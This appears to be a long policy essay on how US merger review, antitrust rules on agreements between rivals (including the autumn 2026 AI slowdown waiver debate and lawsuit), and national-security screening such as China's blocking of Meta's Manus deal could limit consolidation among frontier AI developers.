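US rules exempt a merger from filing when the same person controls both companies. Control means holding at least 50% of the votes or having a contractual right to choose at least half the directors. Patel (2026) argues in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* that SpaceX may have relied on this exemption when it bought xAI. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares but 79% of its votes, so he met the test there. xAI had not published the documents needed to tell whether he also met it at xAI. Neither company would say whether it had filed.

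In January 2026 the FTC listed "Elon R. Musk" as the other party in deals with three investment funds, without naming a company. Two of the funds belonged to Valor Equity Partners, which had just taken part in xAI's $20 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). If those notices concern xAI, the filings treated Musk as the person in control of it. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the FTC's notice for March 2026 again lists Musk as the other party, this time when Tesla and several funds acquired shares in SpaceX.

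The dates also suggest that the companies did not file. SpaceX completed the purchase on 2 February, so without early termination of the waiting period, the companies would have had to file by about 3 January, before xAI had closed the funding round they used to set its price. The FTC's list of early terminations to the end of January does not include the merger.

Musk runs Tesla but owns only about 18% of it, so the exemption did not apply and Tesla had to file in its own name to acquire a small stake in SpaceX. A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would therefore probably need a full filing. So would any merger of today's leading frontier developers, since no one person controls two of them.

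An exempt merger can still violate section 7, so the agencies could sue over the merger of SpaceX and xAI. Patel thought rivals might one day depend on SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit, which would give SpaceX a reason to favour xAI. Anthropic already depends on SpaceX for some of its computing power, though that computing is on the ground. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off to help Grok, the agencies would have a much stronger case than they had in February 2026.

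The Cursor purchase had no such exemption, because Musk did not control Cursor. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* concluded that regulators had approved the purchase. In the United States, however, the closing means only that the waiting period had ended and no court had blocked the deal. It closed 59 days after the final agreement, which is long enough for the initial waiting period but too short for most second requests, unless SpaceX had filed months earlier on the basis of its April option.

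The case for allowing the purchase was reasonable. IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) argued in May that it would probably increase competition, even though it combined some overlapping businesses. Grok's later improvement supports that view, since the purchase strengthened a developer that was behind. A regulator that considered only the loss of an independent coding company would have missed this benefit.

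### Undoing a merger years later

Authorities may find it hard to undo a merger that they allowed by mistake. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC later sued to undo both purchases. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly in social media. Competition from TikTok and YouTube was central to the ruling. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

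The ruling came 13 years after the first purchase, and by then the market had changed so much that the FTC could not prove its case. AI markets may change faster. If a merged developer faced strong Chinese competitors by the time of a trial, a judge might find no monopoly, even if the merger had removed its most important American rival.

But the Meta case is only a partial guide to how a court would treat an AI merger. The FTC sued Meta for monopolisation, which required proof that it had a monopoly. A section 7 suit soon after an AI merger would only require proof that the merger was likely to reduce competition substantially. The harder problem, as with Nvidia and Groq, would be separating staff who had already shared their methods. And if the merged developer had built AGI by then, recreating its old rival might not restore any balance between them.

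### Whether merger control rules out a single developer

Section 7 covers only acquisitions, so it doesn't apply to a developer that gets far ahead through its own research. Other US law prohibits a company from monopolising a market by unfair means, but not from winning customers with a better product. Merger control could even make outpacing more likely if it stopped two trailing developers from combining to catch the leader.

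Merger control can also miss an acquisition that becomes important later, as happened with DeepMind. A developer could buy several promising research groups without any one purchase looking like a threat to competition.

Congress can exempt a particular merger from antitrust law, as it did in 1966 for two rival American football leagues. It could do the same for AI developers, perhaps by presenting their merger as a national project. That seems unlikely at present. In October 2026 the Trump administration described AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A merger would protect those companies from competition even more than that exemption would.

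The government can also let a merger through without changing the law, by deciding not to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* notes that the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, left in February 2026 amid reported disputes with more senior officials. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that in September another senior official, Stanley Woodward, defended political appointees' role in such cases. He said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. Politically connected developers might therefore avoid a federal challenge to a merger that career staff would have opposed.

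Merging AI developers would still have to deal with the states. The federal agencies ended their review of the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna in March 2026, but state attorneys general kept fighting it, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026). California could do the same with an AI deal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, and the state has passed a law that will give its attorney general copies of many federal merger filings. Customers and competitors can also sue, though they rarely do. Foreign authorities are another obstacle, since a merged developer would not want to lose its European business.

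US agencies still bring merger cases in other industries. According to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026), the FTC and 13 states sued in November 2026 to stop a $3.5 billion merger of two veterinary product suppliers. An agency that opposes such a merger would have little excuse for ignoring one between OpenAI and Anthropic, unless the White House wanted it to go through.

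No merger between frontier developers has been blocked, but this is very weak evidence of what would happen to one. Developers would not propose a merger if their lawyers told them it would certainly fail, so authorities would have nothing to block. The record would look the same if authorities were willing to allow such mergers but founders refused to give up control. The known proposals involving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended before any regulator had to decide, so they are no help in choosing between these explanations. A proposal that companies dropped because of antitrust advice would be much better evidence of deterrence, but companies seldom publish that advice.

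Merger control is most likely to stop a merger between two healthy leaders whose customers have few good alternatives. It is least likely to stop the rescue of a failing developer when Chinese models are strong and the US government wants a national champion. Those three conditions could occur together, for example if investment collapsed in the United States while China continued to fund its developers. The agencies might then have to choose between letting a competitor buy the failing company and letting its research group break up.

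## Competition law on rivals who agree to slow down or help each other

A developer could keep an assist pledge without buying anything, so merger review might never apply, but the law on agreements between competitors still would. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" and covers informal understandings as well as signed contracts. This law became a pressing problem for AI developers in the autumn of 2026, when several began talking publicly about slowing down together.

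### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Section 1 would ban most business contracts if courts read it literally, so they treat only a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se". Companies in such an agreement lose as soon as someone proves it existed, whatever their reasons for it. The main examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

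An agreement to stop training or releasing AI models closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls a coordinated pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. To work, a pause needs firm commitments, compliance checks and consequences for cheating, and each of these is also evidence of an agreement.

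Developers that agreed to pause could ask a court to apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's effects on competition, instead of the per se rule, which condemns it outright. Courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and they make an exception where a product can't exist without some cooperation, as in a sports league. But safety may not count for much even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public, calling this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that AI may be different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that relied on it would be taking a large risk, because private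 plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies don't.

The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies section 1 to four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers that each pause on their own, under public pressure, run little risk. A contract to pause whenever one developer's model fails a safety test carries the most risk. Developers have a somewhat better case for the rule of reason if each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tells them all when to pause. A pause required by law is safe, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy.

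### The legality of an assist pledge

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. The promise could take three legal forms:

| What OpenAI does | Agreement between competitors? | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Stops by itself | No | Outside section 1 |
| Agrees with the rival to stop and to help | Yes | Courts would probably weigh the help, and might condemn the promise to stop |
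| Merges with the rival | Yes, until the merger closes | Merger review, then treatment as one company |

OpenAI would not break section 1 by deciding on its own to stop competing. It could also give some help without an agreement, by publishing its safety methods or model weights, though reckless developers could then use them too. Most kinds of useful help would need the rival's consent, and the Charter refers to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that carrying out the pledge might amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output, depending on the details.

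It is legally much easier for a company to help a rival than to agree to stop competing with it. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge contracts for joint research by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, any damages are also limited to the actual loss. The Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict what the partners sell. It could therefore give OpenAI some protection if it lent researchers to Anthropic, but none if it promised to withdraw ChatGPT.

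A promise to stop is easier to defend as part of a larger joint project. Guidelines that the US agencies issued in 2000 said they would weigh a restriction's benefits against its harms if it was reasonably necessary to a genuine combination of the partners' work. If OpenAI moved its chips and staff onto a single training run with Anthropic, it could argue that a competing run would defeat the purpose, but it couldn't argue this if it had only promised to stop. US law may therefore be more lenient towards two developers that pool most of their research than towards two that only agree to slow down.

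European law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave real competition in place. Joint safety testing could meet all four conditions, but an assist pledge between the two leading developers would have difficulty meeting the last. In their 2021 article *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how this law applies to kinds of cooperation ranging from joint safety research to sharing excess profits. They found that some of these strategies conflict with competition law and looked for ways to reconcile the two.

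### Ways to cooperate under existing law

Developers can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The Department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, decline to give a view, or warn that it might sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but it doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

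The guidelines of 2000 also contained "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered research partnerships if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. If OpenAI and Anthropic had pooled their research under that rule, Google, xAI and Meta might have been the three. If Google had also joined, the partners would probably have had to count a Chinese developer to reach three. The zones didn't cover agreements that were illegal per se, so an agreement only to pause development would still have been open to legal challenge.

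The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have not replaced them. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry on the subject. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration in AI can increase competition. In July the agencies were still revising their guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

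The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry for emergencies, offers the strongest existing protection. Under section 708, the government can invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. The Attorney General must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

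An agreement to share warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks would fit section 708 fairly well. A general slowdown would be harder to fit, because the government would have to present slower American AI as a contribution to national defence. Developers also can't use this route without the administration's support.

### The waiver debate of autumn 2026

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Over the weekend of 12–13 September, its chief executive published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress,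 and warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

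On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They argue that the companies made the deal "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

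The case looks weak on the public evidence. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, requires plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since rivals may behave alike without one. Lehane's disclosure helps the plaintiffs by showing that the companies were in contact. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month. The companies also have a constitutional right to ask the government to change the law. The plaintiffs' case could still become stronger if a judge lets it continue and they obtain internal documents. Courts usually take months to decide whether such a case can go ahead, so the suit had probably not passed that stage by early December.

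Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. It appears to have dropped out during negotiations, and there is no sign that Congress had passed any exemption by early December.

The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord gives the companies little legal cover for a slowdown, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval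 of oil companies' price-fixing did not give the companies immunity.

Competition officials were mostly sceptical. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, the companies had approached both Congress and regulators. The administration dismissed their request that month as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 described the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. Another senior US official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The European view in that headline could be right if rivals expose one another's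 mistakes, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, competition can increase risk.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development at the frontier. He also listed steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Neither the law nor these steps require an antitrust waiver.

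### Whether developers need an exemption

The main argument for an exemption is that antitrust law deters safety cooperation. Even if most such cooperation is legal, a company's lawyers may advise against it if it could lead to years in court. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate work on security risks. A 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute would have protected companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", much like the exemption Congress created in 2015 for companies sharing information about cyber threats. The draft's wording clearly covers a warning about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear that it covers an agreement to stop training one. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation and opposes a general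 exemption.

Others think developers already have enough freedom. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance or prompt review letters. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the engineers' case may bar agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, which would make it harder to defend a pause under the rule of reason.

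The third view is that an exemption would protect the leaders. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

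The contest model from the economics of mergers gives some support to this suspicion. Three equal developers competing for a prize worth *V* each spend 2*V*/9 and expect to gain *V*/9. If all three agreed to halve their spending, each would still have the same chance of winning but would expect to gain 2*V*/9, twice as much. A slowdown could therefore be very profitable even if the developers proposed it purely for safety. Outsiders can't tell the motive from the agreement alone, which is a good reason for someone other than the developers to decide when a pause starts and ends.

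The second view seems right for sharing safety information, and a quick set of review letters would probably be enough. Existing law is a real obstacle to a binding slowdown, however. A statute that applied to every developer would remove that obstacle with less risk of favouring the leaders than an exemption that let them write their own terms.

### Whether strict rules on agreements encourage mergers

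Once companies merge, section 1 of the Sherman Act no longer applies to agreements between them. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1, because they have a single set of interests. Google could therefore tell Brain and DeepMind to stop building separate models, and SpaceX can tell Cursor what to work on. Two independent developers making the same arrangement could face a lawsuit. A minority stake does not normally give the same protection, so Google and Anthropic remain separate companies for this purpose. In 2010 the Court ruled that section 1 still applied to American football teams when they licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company, because the teams had separate owners and competing interests.

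This difference could make a merger look like the safer way to cooperate. The economist George Bittlingmayer argued in 1985 that early enforcement of the Sherman Act against cartels helped cause the great wave of American mergers around 1900, though others put more weight on the price wars of the 1890s. Companies at that time faced far weaker merger control. A review of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would now start from a presumption against it, at least on 2025 spending shares.

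A merger is also a poor substitute for a slowdown. In the contest model, if two of three developers merge, their combined expected payoff is *V*/4. If all three instead agreed to halve their spending, the same two would expect a combined 4*V*/9. After a merger, the merged developer still has a reason to race if a strong rival remains outside. Merging would have the full effect of a slowdown only if all the developers joined, and regulators would oppose that merger most strongly.

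The developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that the law has had little effect of this kind so far. They asked for a waiver, held talks without one, signed a voluntary accord and called for legislation. None is known to have proposed a merger to get round section 1. A merger would have one practical advantage over a pause, since a single management can stop its own training runs without verifying what a competitor is doing. That could matter to two developers that had already decided to work together but distrusted each other's promises. The per se rule against a bare pause would give them one more reason to pool their research or merge.

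## National-security screening of cross-border AI deals

Governments also review investments and takeovers for risks to national security, usually where a foreign party is involved. The United States and China each restrict both inbound and outbound AI deals with the other, so an American developer would find it extremely hard to combine with a Chinese one. Screening is much less of an obstacle when both developers are from the same country.

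### How the American committee decides

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It first asks whether the buyer would gain control, meaning the power to decide important matters at the company, even if the buyer never uses that power. A stake of 10% or less doesn't count as control if the investor is purely passive.

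Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a 2018 law also lets CFIUS review some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The review applies only if the investor gets something besides shares, such as a board seat, a board observer seat or access to non-public technical information. A frontier developer with a popular chatbot would probably count as such a business because of its users' data alone.

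The committee then assesses the risk by considering whether the buyer might do harm, how exposed the American business is, and how serious the consequences would be. It has 45 days for a first review and usually 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a problem, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the companies promise, for example, to keep the foreign owner's staff away from source code. If no agreement would be enough, the President has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

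Companies can close many deals without telling the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but it can review them years later, even small ones. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up chip-making assets it had bought in 2024 for about $3 million, after finding that a Chinese citizen controlled the company.

### The other rules in force

| Rules | What they cover | Position in early December 2026 |
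|---|---|---|
| US, inbound (CFIUS) | Foreign control of American businesses, and some smaller stakes | In force |
| US, outbound | American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology | 2025 rule in force, wider version proposed |
| UK | Purchases in sensitive sectors, by buyers of any nationality | In force since January 2022 |
| EU | Investment from outside the EU, with each country deciding | 2019 regulation applies, revised one does not yet |
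| China, inbound | Foreign purchases of sensitive Chinese businesses | In force since 2021 |
| China, outbound | Chinese investment abroad, and the technology and staff that go with it | In force since July 2026 |
| China, technology exports | Transfers of listed technologies | In force, with 23 AI technologies proposed as additions |

The US outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for certain military or surveillance uses, or that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. For other models trained with more than 10²³ operations, the investor only has to notify the Treasury.

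The ban's threshold was too high to cover some very good models. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

Congress put the outbound programme into law in December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter rule. It would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI was advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.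 The final rule is due by 13 March 2027. Investors must follow the old rule until a new one takes effect, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and a purchase made without approval is legally void. Ministers can also review deals in which no shares change hands. Their first ban, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act would therefore probably also cover a deal to license an AI company's technology and hire its staff.

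In the EU, member states decide which investments to block, and the 2019 regulation mainly helps them share information. The revised regulation, which EU negotiators agreed on in December 2025, will require every member state to screen investments in sensitive technologies, including AI. It will start to apply 18 months after it enters into force, so 2027 at the earliest.

### Manus, test by test

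Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In spring 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

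Under China's rules, regulators first decide whether a deal is a foreign investment in China. Formally, the Manus deal was not, because an American company was buying a Singaporean one. But Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, people and data came from, and most of Manus's had come from China.

The next test is whether the business belongs to a sensitive sector. The list includes "key technologies" and important internet services, categories broad enough to cover an AI agent. The buyer must also gain actual control, which it can do by holding more than half the shares or by having a strong influence over the company's staff, finances or technology. Meta had bought the whole company, so it clearly met the control requirement.

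A deal that meets all these conditions needs a filing before it goes ahead, and Meta is not known to have made one. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. China's National Development and Reform Commission opened its review in January 2026. In March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country, according to *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns*.

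The last test is whether the deal threatens national security. On 27 April the commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission's statement was one line long and did not name Meta. The commission gave no reasons, but Zhou reasonably infers that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules.

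American rules probably did not prevent Meta's acquisition. CFIUS had no role because Meta was buying a foreign company. The Treasury's outbound rule has an exception for buying out all of a company's Chinese owners, and Meta had said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

Meta complied with the order. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Meta had separated the two companies' data and told staff to phase out Manus. That month, early investors including China's Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its founders by early September.

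China could enforce its order partly because it had other leverage over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. A buyer with no business there would have had less to lose, though the founders would still have been unable to leave.

The case also shows that a government can undo an AI acquisition within months, at least while the target still works as a separate product. The reversal may not have been complete, though. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Meta had begun building Manus's technology into its own chatbots. The problem would be worse with a frontier developer, because nobody could be sure that the buyer had deleted every copy of the model weights.

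### At most one developer in each bloc

Manus ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and was not a frontier developer. China still reversed that purchase, so it would be very unlikely to let an American company buy DeepSeek or Moonshot. A Chinese company would have almost no chance of getting a purchase of OpenAI or Anthropic past CFIUS and the President. No other purchase of an AI model or agent company is known to have been blocked on security grounds in 2025 or 2026, but few buyers would attempt one between the two countries.

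If these barriers hold, mergers could at most reduce the field to one developer in the American bloc and one in the Chinese bloc. Regulators, founders and boards would probably stop consolidation long before that. The limit still matters because the two remaining developers would belong to rival powers, each with a strong reason to watch the other and keep its own developer going.

But a world with two developers could still have a dominant one. Suppose the American bloc has 70% of the world's AI computing power and the Chinese bloc has 30%. If each bloc merged all its developers, the HHI would be 70² + 30² = 5,800, and the effective number of developers would be 1.7. Screening prevents the two from merging, but the larger developer could still use its extra computing power to pull so far ahead that the smaller one could no longer check it.

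The barriers also depend on politics. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the 2025 law lets the President exempt activities from the outbound rules in the national interest. A US-Chinese agreement on AI could create a joint project that both governments' current rules would forbid. Rhodium Group expects competition over technology to firmly limit Trump's willingness to make deals with China, and the October proposal supports that view.

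### Takeovers and stakes among allies

Governments also screen deals between allies, though less strictly. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel for about $14.9 billion. Trump allowed the deal that June, after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the US government a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions. A government could likewise let a foreign buyer acquire an AI developer in return for a say in how the buyer runs the company.

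American companies could probably buy some AI developers in allied countries. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before Britain had its current screening law. France would probably be much less willing to let an American company buy Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. French screening generally applies to EU investors only when they take control, so ASML's stake probably needed no approval.

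ASML's investment helped Mistral stay independent, without an American owner. If France also blocked any foreign sale of Mistral, the minimum number of developers left after mergers would rise from two to three. But Mistral's models are well behind the best, so it would do little to constrain the other two.

Funds from the Gulf states have bought stakes in most of the leading American AI start-ups. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it. CFIUS requires a filing when a largely state-owned foreign company takes 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business, but these stakes are far smaller. A fund can usually avoid review altogether by giving up board seats and technical access.

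Like the cloud and chip companies that have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, MGX could gain from a merger, but it would need much more influence to arrange one than its shares provide. Besides money, a Gulf government could withhold the land and electricity it supplies for data centres that American developers want to use.

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows how security conditions can pull a third country towards one bloc. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had already sold its shares in Chinese companies under American pressure, and it reportedly agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. The pressure came mainly from export controls, because G42 needed American chips and the US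 government could refuse to license their export. CFIUS played a smaller role because Microsoft was investing abroad.

G42 became more dependent on an American developer without having to merge with it. If other countries also have to choose between the United States and China, their AI companies will find it harder to stay independent of both.

### Technology and staff that move without a takeover

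Screening laws mostly cover investments, so they usually don't apply to a researcher who takes a job abroad. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Hiring researchers one at a time can help a trailing developer catch up, but it doesn't put two developers under the same control.

China's new outbound investment regulation covers companies that, alongside an investment, send technical staff abroad, give technical guidance across borders or train people abroad, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*. A company can't use such arrangements to transfer technology whose export China restricts. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that founders who have to spend time in China, even temporarily, may bring their company under the regulation. Officials can order investors to unwind a deal and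 ban them from investing abroad for up to three years, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Developers of other important models would need an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet and that technology already public would be exempt. Public comments closed on 15 November, and China appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

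The draft would make it harder for a Chinese developer to help an American one under a pledge like OpenAI's assist clause, because handing over its best unreleased weights would risk breaching export law. The Chinese developer could still publish the weights if the government allowed it, but every other developer could then use them too.

### When security favours a merger at home

Concern about foreign rivals can also lead a government to encourage mergers among its own companies. China merged its two largest train makers into CRRC in 2015, partly to stop them from undercutting each other abroad. American officials reportedly cited competition with Huawei as a reason to let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper. Such mergers don't always go through. The Chinese chip designer Hygon and the supercomputer maker Sugon announced a merger in May 2025 and called it off that December.

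The contest model from the economics of mergers shows when such a policy would make sense. Suppose there are two American developers and two Chinese ones, all equal, so each country has a 50% chance of winning the race. If the American pair merged and saved nothing, there would be three equal players and the American chance would fall to a third. Pooling would have to cut the cost of progress by a third to bring it back to 50%, so a government that wants to win should favour the merger only if it would save more than that. The model probably exaggerates what a country loses when two research teams become one, because it treats the merged company as a single entrant. But the main argument against a national champion is still that two independent attempts can be better than one, and the model captures this.

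If pooling cuts costs by more than a third, the American merger also lowers China's chances, which gives China a reason to merge its own developers. Each government would be acting for its own security, and the result could be a world with two developers.

Screening can also encourage domestic mergers in a less deliberate way, by removing foreign buyers and investors. If an American developer ran out of money, a Chinese bidder could not rescue it, and a Gulf fund might face limits on how much control it could take. The remaining buyers would mostly be large American technology companies, several of which build their own frontier models. Chinese developers have a similar problem, because the United States restricts investment in them and the Chinese government said in April 2026 that it would examine foreign investment in AI more closely. A struggling Chinese developer would therefore be more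 likely to be bought by Alibaba or Tencent.

A government that protects a national champion from foreign buyers may keep one more developer in the market, as France might do with Mistral. The effect on the number of developers depends on whether the government pays to keep the company independent or only limits who can buy it.

### What screening statistics leave out

CFIUS received 325 filings in 2024, and the President blocked one deal, involving a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine near a missile base. These figures understate how often screening stops foreign purchases because, as with mergers between rivals, lawyers warn clients off hopeless deals before they file. If 100 buyers consider a purchase, 90 drop it on legal advice, and the committee clears nine of the other ten, the approval rate is 90%, even though only nine of the 100 deals go ahead.

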